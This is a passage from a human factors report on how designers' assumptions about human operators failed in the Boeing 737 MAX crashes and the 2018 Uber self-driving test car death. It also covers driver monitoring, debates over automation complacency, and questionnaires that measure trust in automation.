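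Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models. To assess the MCAS failure, it had pilots in an engineering simulator respond to a stabilizer that moved as fast and for as long as MCAS would move it. Boeing concluded that a crew would notice the failure from the turning trim wheel in the cockpit, the change in flight path or the heavier feel of the control column, and could return to level flight with the column alone or by trimming. It also concluded that if the nose-down trim continued, the crew would recognise a runaway stabilizer and carry out the procedure for it.

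By this reasoning, the failure was "major", meaning that it would at worst reduce the crew's control of the aircraft, remove some redundancy or add to their workload. Boeing then had to show only that the systems behind MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard, which are weaker than those for a hazardous or catastrophic one. In March 2016, Boeing decided to change MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. Pilots evaluated the failure in a simulator again, and it was still graded major.

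On the scale certification engineers commonly use, a major failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one once in a billion. A single fault must never be enough to cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would not respond in time, it would have had to conclude that a false reading from one sensor could lead to a crash, and a design that acted on one sensor would not have been acceptable.

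If the fault occurred once in 100,000 flight hours, the highest rate allowed for a major failure, crews could fail to correct it only once in 10,000 times to keep the resulting crashes down to one in a billion hours. The SPAR-H method for estimating human error in nuclear plants starts from one misdiagnosis in 100 under normal conditions. Two of the three crews in the NTSB's report crashed. Three flights cannot establish a failure rate, and other crews may have corrected the fault without attracting attention. But if the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of at least two crashes in three such flights would be about 3 in 100 million.

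Boeing also assumed a simpler failure than the one pilots faced. The crew of Lion Air 610 trimmed the nose back up, much as Boeing expected, but MCAS started again five seconds after each correction. Boeing expected crews to recognise "continuous" nose-down trim as a runaway, but MCAS trimmed in bursts with pauses between them. The turning trim wheel was a weaker clue than it seemed, because pilots were used to seeing it turn by itself. The 737's speed trim system, which Boeing had extended to create MCAS, already moved the stabilizer automatically in manual flight.

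### What the simulator test left out

In the simulator, Boeing made the stabilizer move directly and did not simulate the sensor fault, so the pilots had to deal with only a turning trim wheel, a heavier column and a falling nose. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement whatever its cause. But the cause determines what else happens in the cockpit. Other systems used the same sensor, so one false reading also set off the stick shaker and the IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE alerts, which meant that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings did not match. The Ethiopian crew also got a general Master Caution alert.

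These warnings called for different responses. A stick shaker normally means that the pilot should lower the nose, so a pilot who believed it had some reason to accept MCAS pushing the nose down. The airspeed and altitude alerts each had a checklist, and neither was the one for a runaway stabilizer. The Lion Air crew that landed safely worked through all three checklists. The NTSB found that the accident crews, faced with this combination of alerts, did not begin the runaway stabilizer procedure at the first nose-down input, when Boeing had assumed they would.

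The crews had far fewer alarms than the operators at Three Mile Island, but they also had to find one fault behind many symptoms. Boeing had considered and rejected an indicator light for MCAS, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee also reported that an alert for disagreement between the two angle of attack sensors, the fault both crews faced, was not working on the MAX.

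Regulators had known about the general problem for years. In 1996, an FAA team wrote that secondary warnings in some aircraft made it hard for crews to tell which system had failed first. French investigators similarly found that the crew of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, could not quickly diagnose blocked airspeed probes from a series of failure messages.

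FAA rules already required alerts to be understandable when several came on together. The FAA let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly if, among other conditions, the controls and warnings were designed to minimise crew errors. Boeing assumed this without testing how pilots would cope with all the alerts from a failed sensor, so it had not shown that the MAX met that design condition.

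### How quickly pilots respond

The House committee blames the crashes partly on faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. The assumed time was about four seconds. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), an industry group, explains where this figure came from, drawing on a joint review of the certification by several aviation authorities. Under FAA guidance, test pilots who deliberately trigger a malfunction wait before correcting it, allowing one second to recognise it and one to three seconds to react. Manufacturers appear to have assumed from this, when designing aircraft, that airline pilots would respond correctly within four seconds.

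The joint review found no studies to support the FAA's figures. It also pointed out that test pilots know which malfunction is coming and what to do, while airline pilots on a routine flight expect nothing to go wrong. Even test pilots could be slower than the guidance implied. The House committee describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS input and judged the outcome "catastrophic".

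*Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024) reviews research on pilot performance for the FAA. In a series of simulator studies from the early 1980s, pilots took 2 to 3 seconds to detect an alert that required immediate action, 5 to 6 seconds to decide what to do, and 1 to 2 seconds to begin doing it, for a total of 8 to 11 seconds. The table lists these results alongside other response times.

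| Situation | Response time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction, as assumed in design | up to 4 seconds | GAMA |
| Unwanted MCAS input, Boeing test pilot, 2012 | more than 10 seconds | House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure |
| Alert requiring immediate action, simulator studies of the 1980s | 8 to 11 seconds | Cardosi and colleagues |
| Command from an early collision avoidance system | 1 to 7 seconds | Cardosi and colleagues |
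| The same kind of command after 40 seconds' warning | under 2 seconds on average | Cardosi and colleagues |
| Unexpected autopilot action, for the 7 of 16 pilots who understood it | 18 seconds on average | Cardosi and colleagues |
| Bird strike in both engines, NTSB's working figure | 35 seconds | Cardosi and colleagues |

The first nose-down input lasted 9 or 10 seconds on all three Lion Air and Ethiopian flights. A pilot who reacted after 4 seconds would have stopped it before it was half complete, but one who took 8 to 11 seconds would have let it run nearly or entirely to the end.

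The collision avoidance results show that pilots can respond within the assumed four seconds when they expect a command and know what it means. In the 1980s studies, however, they spent most of their time deciding what to do, the step that confusing alerts are most likely to prolong.

One study in the review examined an automation surprise, in which an automated system does something the pilot didn't expect and can't readily explain. Sixteen pilots from a French aerospace engineering school flew a simulator in which air traffic control told them to speed up and descend 5,000 feet. The autopilot levelled off because the descent would have taken the aircraft over its speed limit. This surprised 9 of the pilots. The other 7 worked out what had happened and reduced their speed after an average of 18 seconds. When the researchers added a cue showing the conflict between the pilot's settings and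 the autopilot, all the pilots responded correctly, and faster. The autopilot worked as designed throughout, so the pilots' difficulty came entirely from not understanding it.

A strong startle may also affect a person's thinking for up to 30 seconds, according to research cited by a speaker at a seminar the Flight Safety Foundation covered. The foundation's *Managing the Unexpected* describes a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed. A manufacturer that relies on its own test pilots' reaction times may therefore underestimate how long its customers' pilots will need.

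None of these figures can simply replace the four seconds. The 1980s studies used a single aircraft, and in the French study the researchers did not account for the pilots' experience with automated functions, which ranged from 15 to 700 hours. The NTSB cited no data for the 35 seconds it used in its analysis of the 2009 Hudson River ditching. Cardosi and colleagues regard simulator results as a best case and warn against applying data from one group of pilots to all pilots. The evidence supports measuring pilots' response to each serious failure, with all its alerts, rather than using any fixed allowance, even a longer one.

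### Trust in a function that pilots did not know about

MCAS was largely unknown before the Lion Air crash, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The House committee found that Boeing had not told pilots about the function and had removed references to it from their documents. The committee linked this to Boeing's commercial aim of letting pilots of earlier 737s move to the MAX without simulator training.

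In Lee and See's terms, the Lion Air pilots had no information about the performance, process or purpose of MCAS, so they could not have trusted it too much or too little. They could only trust the aircraft as a whole, and experience with earlier 737s gave them good reason to. Once the sensor failed, they needed to distrust the captain's airspeed, altitude and stick shaker, keep trusting the first officer's instruments, and suspect an automatic function that no one had described to them. Lee and See would call this highly specific trust. A pilot can hardly achieve it without knowing which systems share a sensor.

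The Ethiopian crew flew after Boeing and the FAA had told operators about the problem. The crew discussed the cutout switches within a few minutes of takeoff, so the new information may well have helped them identify the problem. But according to Aviation Week, regulators had required airlines to give pilots only written instructions, not formal training. Reading that a function may push the nose down does not prepare pilots well to recognize when it is happening in a noisy cockpit.

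The FAA could not watch thousands of airline crews deal with the fault, so it trusted Boeing's account of how they would behave. That account followed the accepted method and used assumptions about pilots from the FAA's own guidance, which probably made it look sounder than it was. The FAA was in effect approving its own assumptions, which Boeing had applied to a new system without testing them under the relevant conditions.

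The House committee attributes the FAA's failure to regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. The charge deserves attention because the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation that gathered an estimated 600,000 pages of records. But a fully independent reviewer who followed the same guidance could have accepted these particular assumptions too, so capture isn't needed to explain why the FAA did. The committee makes a stronger case that the regulations themselves needed repair if, as Boeing and the FAA both suggested, the certification had complied with them and the aircraft could still crash twice in five months. The NTSB was also worried that manufacturers had used similar assumptions for other airliners.

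### Could the crews have saved the aircraft?

The procedure for a runaway stabilizer predated both crashes. Pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, move the cutout switches and trim by hand. The Lion Air crew on the earlier flight used it successfully and landed, even though nobody had told them about MCAS. This is good evidence that the fault was survivable.

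The argument that the crew should have coped is stronger for the Ethiopian flight. On November 7, 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive describing the effects of a false angle of attack reading and telling pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. But the crew appears to have reconnected the stabilizer motor, according to the recorder data. In March 2022 comments to the Ethiopian investigators, quoted by Aviation Week, the NTSB wrote that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have allowed the crew to recover. It also called the Ethiopian finding that crews lacked documentation about MCAS misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to all operators four months before the crash.

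The NTSB's 2019 report found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from Boeing's assumptions, including on the flight that landed safely. That crew corrected several nose-down inputs before they noticed the pattern, and the captain then reconnected the motor to try it again. Their success shows that a crew could recover with enough time and luck, but Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. When it published the report, the NTSB said that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions, so it does not settle how well they performed.

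Serious mistakes by the Ethiopian pilots would therefore not show that Boeing's grade of "major" was right. That grade was right only if very few crews would fail to correct the fault, and some pilots of any widely sold airliner will be inexperienced, tired or distracted. The NTSB notes that experts generally want aircraft designed so that a human error has limited consequences. MCAS did not meet that standard, because a crew that was slow to correct it could lose the aircraft within minutes.

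### What the law and the FAA changed

The MAX returned to service in the United States after the FAA approved a redesign in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares the two sensors' readings and makes only one input each time the angle of attack becomes too high, so pilots no longer have to stop a repeated fault caused by one bad sensor. In October 2020, the FAA had published a draft report on pilot training for the aircraft, after nine days of evaluation by a board from several aviation authorities.

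In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed manufacturers' assumptions about pilots. GAMA reproduces the main provisions. For each significant change to an existing design, the manufacturer must assess how individual errors and failures would affect the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times, and give the FAA its data and assumptions. The act also ordered an expert review of assumptions about pilots, including how they respond to several conflicting alerts. Once the FAA has issued regulations based on that review, it may not certify a new or amended airliner unless the manufacturer shows, through test data, analysis or other technical validation, that its assumptions about response times are realistic.

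The act also requires manufacturers to carry out operational evaluations with airline pilots of varying experience, including some from foreign airlines. Several FAA evaluators told Cardosi and colleagues that foreign pilots would make results harder to interpret, because the FAA does not control their training and some cultures discourage people from admitting difficulty. Cardosi and colleagues agree that results vary more when pilots do, so evaluators need to test more pilots to see a reliable trend. This is a fair point about method, but Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines operated the two aircraft that crashed. If evaluators exclude that variation, they learn little about whether the design can tolerate it.

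Guidance for engineers has changed more slowly than the law. In May 2023, GAMA found that there was still no guidance on how to validate the assumptions about crews in a hazard assessment, although European regulators had published a memorandum on human factors in such assessments in 2022. The FAA's list of guidance, *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, was last updated in September 2025 and still includes the 1988 circular on safety assessment and the two circulars that contain the short response times for test flights. The list may be out of date, since the FAA published a draft replacement for the 1988 circular in December 2022 and adopted a new rule on system safety assessments in August 2024.

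The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019, and Indonesia's final report on Lion Air 610 repeated all of them, according to later NTSB testimony. The clearest progress is on the MAX itself. The NTSB wanted Boeing to reassess the aircraft, considering all the possible alerts, and to improve its design, procedures or training where necessary. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Safety board backs FAA on Max fixes* reports that, in a September 2020 letter, the NTSB called the proposed changes to pilot procedures "generally consistent with the intent" of its recommendation. The NTSB also described the FAA's expanded safety assessments as positive progress on another recommendation.

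The NTSB also asked the FAA to require the same reassessment for every other US-certified airliner and to notify foreign regulators. The 2020 act covers new and amended designs, so it does not by itself require manufacturers to reassess all aircraft already flying.

Two more recommendations were for the FAA to develop reliable methods for checking assumptions about pilots and then write those methods into its rules. This work was far from complete in 2024. Cardosi and colleagues found no valid way to reliably predict how pilots would behave in actual operations, and the FAA was still collecting data on pilot performance. Since then, GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* has published industry methods for predicting crew errors and choosing test pilots, and Fercho and Watson (2026) have produced an aid for FAA staff evaluating the human factors of one kind of cockpit guidance display.

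The remaining two recommendations were to set standards for systems that tell a crew which action to take first when several alerts come on, and then to require their installation. More than four years later, Cardosi and colleagues still listed the management of developing faults as a research gap. Until airliners have such systems, crews will often have to work out which of several alerts matters most, as the pilots of both MAX aircraft had to.

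## Driving automation: people were expected to keep watching the road

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running on automated driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* describes her death as the first involving an autonomous test vehicle. The car belonged to the Advanced Technologies Group of the ride-hailing company Uber, and a paid operator sat in the driver's seat in case the software made a mistake. Boeing had expected pilots to correct a rare fault within seconds. Uber expected its operator to react about as quickly, and also to keep watching for mistakes while the car drove itself.

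### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video of the road and the operator. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead and the car was travelling at 44 mph. Over the next four seconds the software classified her in several different ways.

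| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
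| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions. Whenever it changed the object's type, it discarded those positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. The designers also had not programmed it to assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber knew about this hazard and in effect left it to its operators, whom it trained to look out for jaywalkers. Operators told the NTSB that they encountered jaywalkers routinely.

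At 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding Herzberg required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to apply. The limit was 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road. Uber had programmed the software to hold off braking for one second in such emergencies while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. The car did not alert the operator when this pause began. Uber said it was worried that false alarms could make the car manoeuvre violently for no reason.

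After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late for that, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Besides the pause, Uber limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up. The car had about 22 metres left when the emergency began. Braking at the maximum permitted force over that distance would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph if the brakes had reached that force at once. With the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph.

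The car came from Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system active and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre that re-enacted the crash with a dummy also found that a standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

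### One operator instead of two

According to the NTSB, Uber's plan for emergencies assumed that an attentive operator would recognise a hazard and take control in time. Operators were told to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging simpler and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody else was in the car to notice if the driver stopped watching. Cruise, the self-driving affiliate of General Motors, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

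The operator on the night of the crash spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The last time, she looked down 6 seconds before impact and for 5 seconds, almost the whole time the software was reclassifying Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin braking, and judged that this was probably enough. Pilots needed much more time in the 1980s alert studies, but braking for a person in the road is a far more practised response than diagnosing a cockpit alert.

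She could respond quickly when something prompted her. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car sounded an alert because the software was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. Uber's design worked when the car alerted her, but in the crash it depended on her noticing a problem that the software had not yet detected.

Uber also had evidence against its assumption that operators would keep watching the road. Supervisors seldom checked the videos of operators, usually only after someone reported a possible violation, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. It treated the violations as individual failings, though catching 18 operators through such infrequent checks suggested a problem with the job. The company later acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the job would be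 for its drivers, Streetsblog USA reported.

### Why watching is harder than driving

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance applies to displays on which very little happens. There is plenty to see on a road, but when the automation works well, the operator rarely has a reason to act on any of it. Bainbridge considered this among the worst kinds of job, "very boring but very responsible". Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the work better than a person, but they still ask a person to check that it is working.

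A gradual decline in vigilance doesn't fully explain what happened in Tempe. The operator's longest look away, 26.5 seconds, came only about a quarter of an hour after the car reached a public road. Streaming records show a television programme playing on her account from 9:16 p.m., shortly before that, so she evidently had not spent half an hour trying to concentrate before her attention faded. Low workload is a better explanation, together with what she had learned from driving the same 11-mile loop in autonomous mode 73 times, because someone who expects to have nothing to do may bring entertainment.

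People who stop watching also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) quotes definitions under which a driver who steers and monitors the road is "in the loop", one who only monitors is "on the loop", and one who does not monitor is "out of the loop", even with both hands on the wheel. Uber needed its operator to stay on the loop. When she looked up one second before impact, she had to find Herzberg, work out that the car was not going to stop and then act. A driver who had been watching would only have had to act.

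Watching without steering may also slow drivers' reactions. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later when the car was driving than when they drove themselves. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard fully developed. This supports Bainbridge's more general point that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

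### What a long run without errors teaches

Operators learn how far to trust a system largely from using it, but a dangerous system can perform perfectly for a long time. Suppose a car makes a life-threatening mistake once in every 100 laps of a test route. An operator who drives 73 laps has a 48 percent chance of never seeing one. If the mistake happens once in 10,000 laps, the chance is over 99 percent. Someone who has driven 73 laps without seeing a mistake therefore can't tell which car they are in, although one is a hundred times more dangerous than the other.

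The company has evidence from more trips than any single operator. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and over that many trips even the safer of these hypothetical cars would have made about five dangerous mistakes. An operator's trust can be reasonable given what that operator has seen and still be badly calibrated.

Higher reliability makes the problem worse. The NTSB reviewed research from air traffic control, industrial monitoring and other fields, and concluded that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. Bainbridge had already concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She did not think designers should make the machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because operators would then stop trusting it. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but Uber's software gave no outward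 sign that it could not classify the object ahead.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also removed the one-second pause, kept Volvo's braking system on and capped the speed at 25 mph. These changes to how the car drives are safer to rely on than the measures to keep people attentive, because people monitor reliable machines poorly and the driving changes make a lapse less deadly.

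### Drivers who bought the car

Many cars on sale can steer, keep their distance and slow down for traffic, but need a driver who watches constantly. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, on a scale from 0 to 5. Like Uber, manufacturers that sell it assume that people will keep watching the road, but they have much less control over those people. Uber's operators had at least three weeks of training and an employer who could dismiss them. A car owner may have had only a short demonstration from a salesperson, and is also supposed to know which situations the system can't handle.

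Product names are part of what Norman called the system image. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, identified by name only. Of those asked about Tesla's Autopilot, 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with a third or fewer for each of the other systems. Some of them had surely heard of Autopilot in the news, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the name from that of Tesla's reputation. From October 2020, Tesla also let customers try "Full Self-Driving" Beta, another Level 2 system. Its name suggested that the car could drive itself, but Tesla warned customers by email to stay vigilant and keep their hands on the wheel.

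Volvo tested both parts of the obvious remedy, which is to explain the system's limits and make sure people watch the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Pipkorn and colleagues reanalyse the two experiments in which drivers, 76 in total, each met an obstacle after half an hour of almost faultless automated driving.

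The car appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver hidden in the back seat was controlling it. Researchers told participants beforehand to supervise the car and intervene when necessary, and gave examples of things it could not handle, including objects in the lane. Sixty participants learned this in detailed classroom training, and the other 16 read written instructions. Participants who looked away too long or too often got a warning, and some also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

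The participants followed another car at up to 70 km/h. At the end, that car swerved aside, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car in the lane about 60 metres, or 3 seconds, ahead. The participants had had a brief view of the obstacle from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before reaching it. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers, or 28 percent, hit the obstacle. Almost everyone was looking at the road during the last 2 seconds. Of the drivers who crashed, some never touched the wheel and only about half began to steer. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not help, since 9 of the 30 with that requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. The type of obstacle made no real difference to the crash rate either.

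Drivers who trusted the car more were more likely to crash. Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 with low trust. The high-trust drivers typically started steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, against 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. Nearly all the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it might not.

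Of the cases in this section, this one gives the clearest evidence that a driver can meet every visible requirement of supervision and still fail to supervise. But participants rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just driven into an inflatable car has a motive to say they trusted the automation, so Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link as an association, not proof of cause. People on a closed track with researchers in the back seat may also feel safer than they would on a motorway. Even so, 30 minutes of good performance outweighed an explicit warning for more than a quarter of the drivers. The effect may be stronger for owners, who may have seen years of good performance and barely remember the warning.

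### Monitoring the driver

Carmakers have mostly responded to inattention by monitoring drivers for it. After a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged and to alert those who were not. It found inattention and overreliance on automation in both that crash and a 2018 crash in Culver City, California.

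Turning force on the steering wheel is one sign that a driver is present, but it is a poor measure of attention. Tesla users quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described forgetting to nudge the wheel while on a phone call or listening to music, until the car beeped and made them take over. Another found it hard to get the car to detect their hands on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. A camera that tracks the eyes is a closer measure of attention, but most of the drivers who crashed on Volvo's track would have passed its check in the final seconds before the crash.

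Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead. The first option can work well. In related experiments, no drivers crashed when the automation alerted them to take over before they met the same kind of obstacle. But a car can only alert drivers to problems it can detect, and Uber's software failed because it did not detect a problem until 1.2 seconds before impact.

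US regulators have treated the design of these safeguards as the manufacturer's responsibility. In December 2023, after an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings to inattentive drivers. The following April, the agency began investigating whether the update was adequate. That month it also opened an investigation into Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on approved highways and uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. Cars using BlueCruise had hit stationary vehicles at night, and people had died. The agency moved that investigation to a more advanced stage in January 2025. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed Autopilot misleadingly.

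### Does "complacency" explain anything?

The NTSB attributed the Tempe operator's distraction to automation complacency, and criticised Uber for not recognising that risk. Some researchers doubt that complacency explains anything. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific one. They argue that the concept replaces one label with another without breaking the behaviour down into things researchers can measure, that no observation could prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for.

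The NTSB report is open to the first objection, that the reasoning is circular. It defines complacency as a drop in performance caused by inadequate monitoring, then attributes the operator's failure to monitor to complacency. In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker makes the same objection to a later model that links complacency to biased attention and lost situation awareness. This matters in practice because practitioners have had to answer in court for "losing" situation awareness, when investigators infer that loss only from the bad outcome.

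Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to this criticism in 2008, mainly to defend the concepts of situation awareness, workload and trust. They cited many experiments that measured these states through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings. If researchers can measure a state separately from performance, they can test whether it predicts performance, so the idea can turn out to be false.

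The Volvo experiments partly support both sides. Researchers recorded where participants looked during the half hour before the obstacle appeared, and 70 percent of those who later crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead. Measuring attention before the outcome avoids circular reasoning. But the same drivers looked at the obstacle and still hit it, so too little looking cannot be the whole explanation. "Complacency" could describe both the operator in Tempe, who was not watching, and a driver on the track who watched and waited for the car to brake. A camera might have helped the operator but would have done little for the driver on the track. Investigators who use the word should therefore say which they mean.

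A reply to Dekker, *Broken components versus broken systems*, proposes that systems, rather than people, lose situation awareness. The Tempe crash fits this view well. The car's sensors had detected something in the road 5.6 seconds before impact, and the operator could have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The joint cognitive system of car and operator had both the information and the ability to act on it, but the design provided no way to connect the two.

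### Who took the blame

Investigators have long tended to blame whoever was closest to the failure. *Perspectives on Human Error* says that reviews of military flying accidents in 1947 blamed pilot error because other pilots had flown the aircraft successfully. The psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones then studied pilots at work and traced many of the errors to the design of the instruments and controls.

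The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this pattern in automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had limited control over an automated system bears the moral and legal responsibility for its failure, which protects the technology and its maker. Three Mile Island is one of her examples.

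The legal outcome in Tempe partly fits the idea, because prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. Shepardson reported for Reuters that they charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. According to LAist, the prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time.

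The idea fits less well in other respects. Elish is concerned with people who had little control, but Vasquez could have stopped the car. The streaming records are hard to reconcile with an honest lapse of attention, although her lawyers said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on another. She had also told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its data contradict this. Uber also received some of the blame. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber shut down its testing in Arizona.

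Vasquez was responsible for what she did, and the prosecutor could fairly say so. But "one job" understates what Uber had asked of her. She had to watch a car that almost never needed her to intervene, log its behaviour, work without the colleague who used to sit beside her, and do the emergency braking that Uber had taken out of the software. Punishing her does not make the next operator better at that job.

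Courts can also divide responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two thirds of the fault for a 2019 Florida crash to the driver and one third to Tesla. The car was on Autopilot when it killed a young woman while the driver was looking for a phone he had dropped. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. The driver had admitted being distracted, as prosecutors said Vasquez was, but this jury also had to decide how much Tesla had contributed by relying on him to watch the road.

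## How trust, reliance, understanding and workload are measured

The link between trust and crashes on Volvo's test track is based on a trust rating that participants gave after they had hit or missed the obstacle. Researchers can watch what a person does with a machine, but trust is an attitude, so they have to ask about it or infer it. They can't observe understanding or workload directly either. Each needs its own instrument, and a design team that picks the wrong one may mistakenly conclude that its assumptions about users are correct.

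### Trust questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, developed what became the field's most popular trust questionnaire. They wanted to base it on what people mean by trust, because earlier questionnaires were based on theories of it. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped them choose 96 words, and 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Another 30 people then compared every pair among 30 of the words. The researchers grouped the words that people found similar and wrote a statement for each group, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system". Users rate the 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

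None of these participants was judging a particular machine. Jian and colleagues called for experiments to check that ratings and use both fall when a system gets worse. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* tested ratings but not use. In two studies, people gave higher ratings to AI applications that scenarios portrayed as performing better or having more integrity. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the questionnaire skews answers towards positive ratings, so a score a little above the midpoint is weak evidence that users trust a system.

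Researchers also disagree about whether to combine the answers into one score. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because words that people linked to one were almost never linked to the other. This shows that the words have opposite meanings, but a user can still feel both trust and distrust towards the same machine. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) found that answers about AI fit two factors, with seven statements measuring trust and five measuring distrust, and judged a single score inadequate. Suppose a user is fairly confident in a system but also fairly wary of it, and marks 5 out of 7 for every statement. Once the distrust answers are reversed, the user's average is about 4.2, almost the same as that of an indifferent user who marks 4 throughout, even though the wary user may check the system's work much more often.

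Newer scales refer specifically to AI. Robert Hoffman and colleagues published one in 2023 with eight statements, including ones about whether the tool's outputs are predictable and whether it does better than a novice would. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used four statements adapted from research on buyers and sellers, including one about whether the AI has the user's best interests in mind. Participants answered the four very consistently, which suggests the statements were worded well, though they still may not measure trust accurately.

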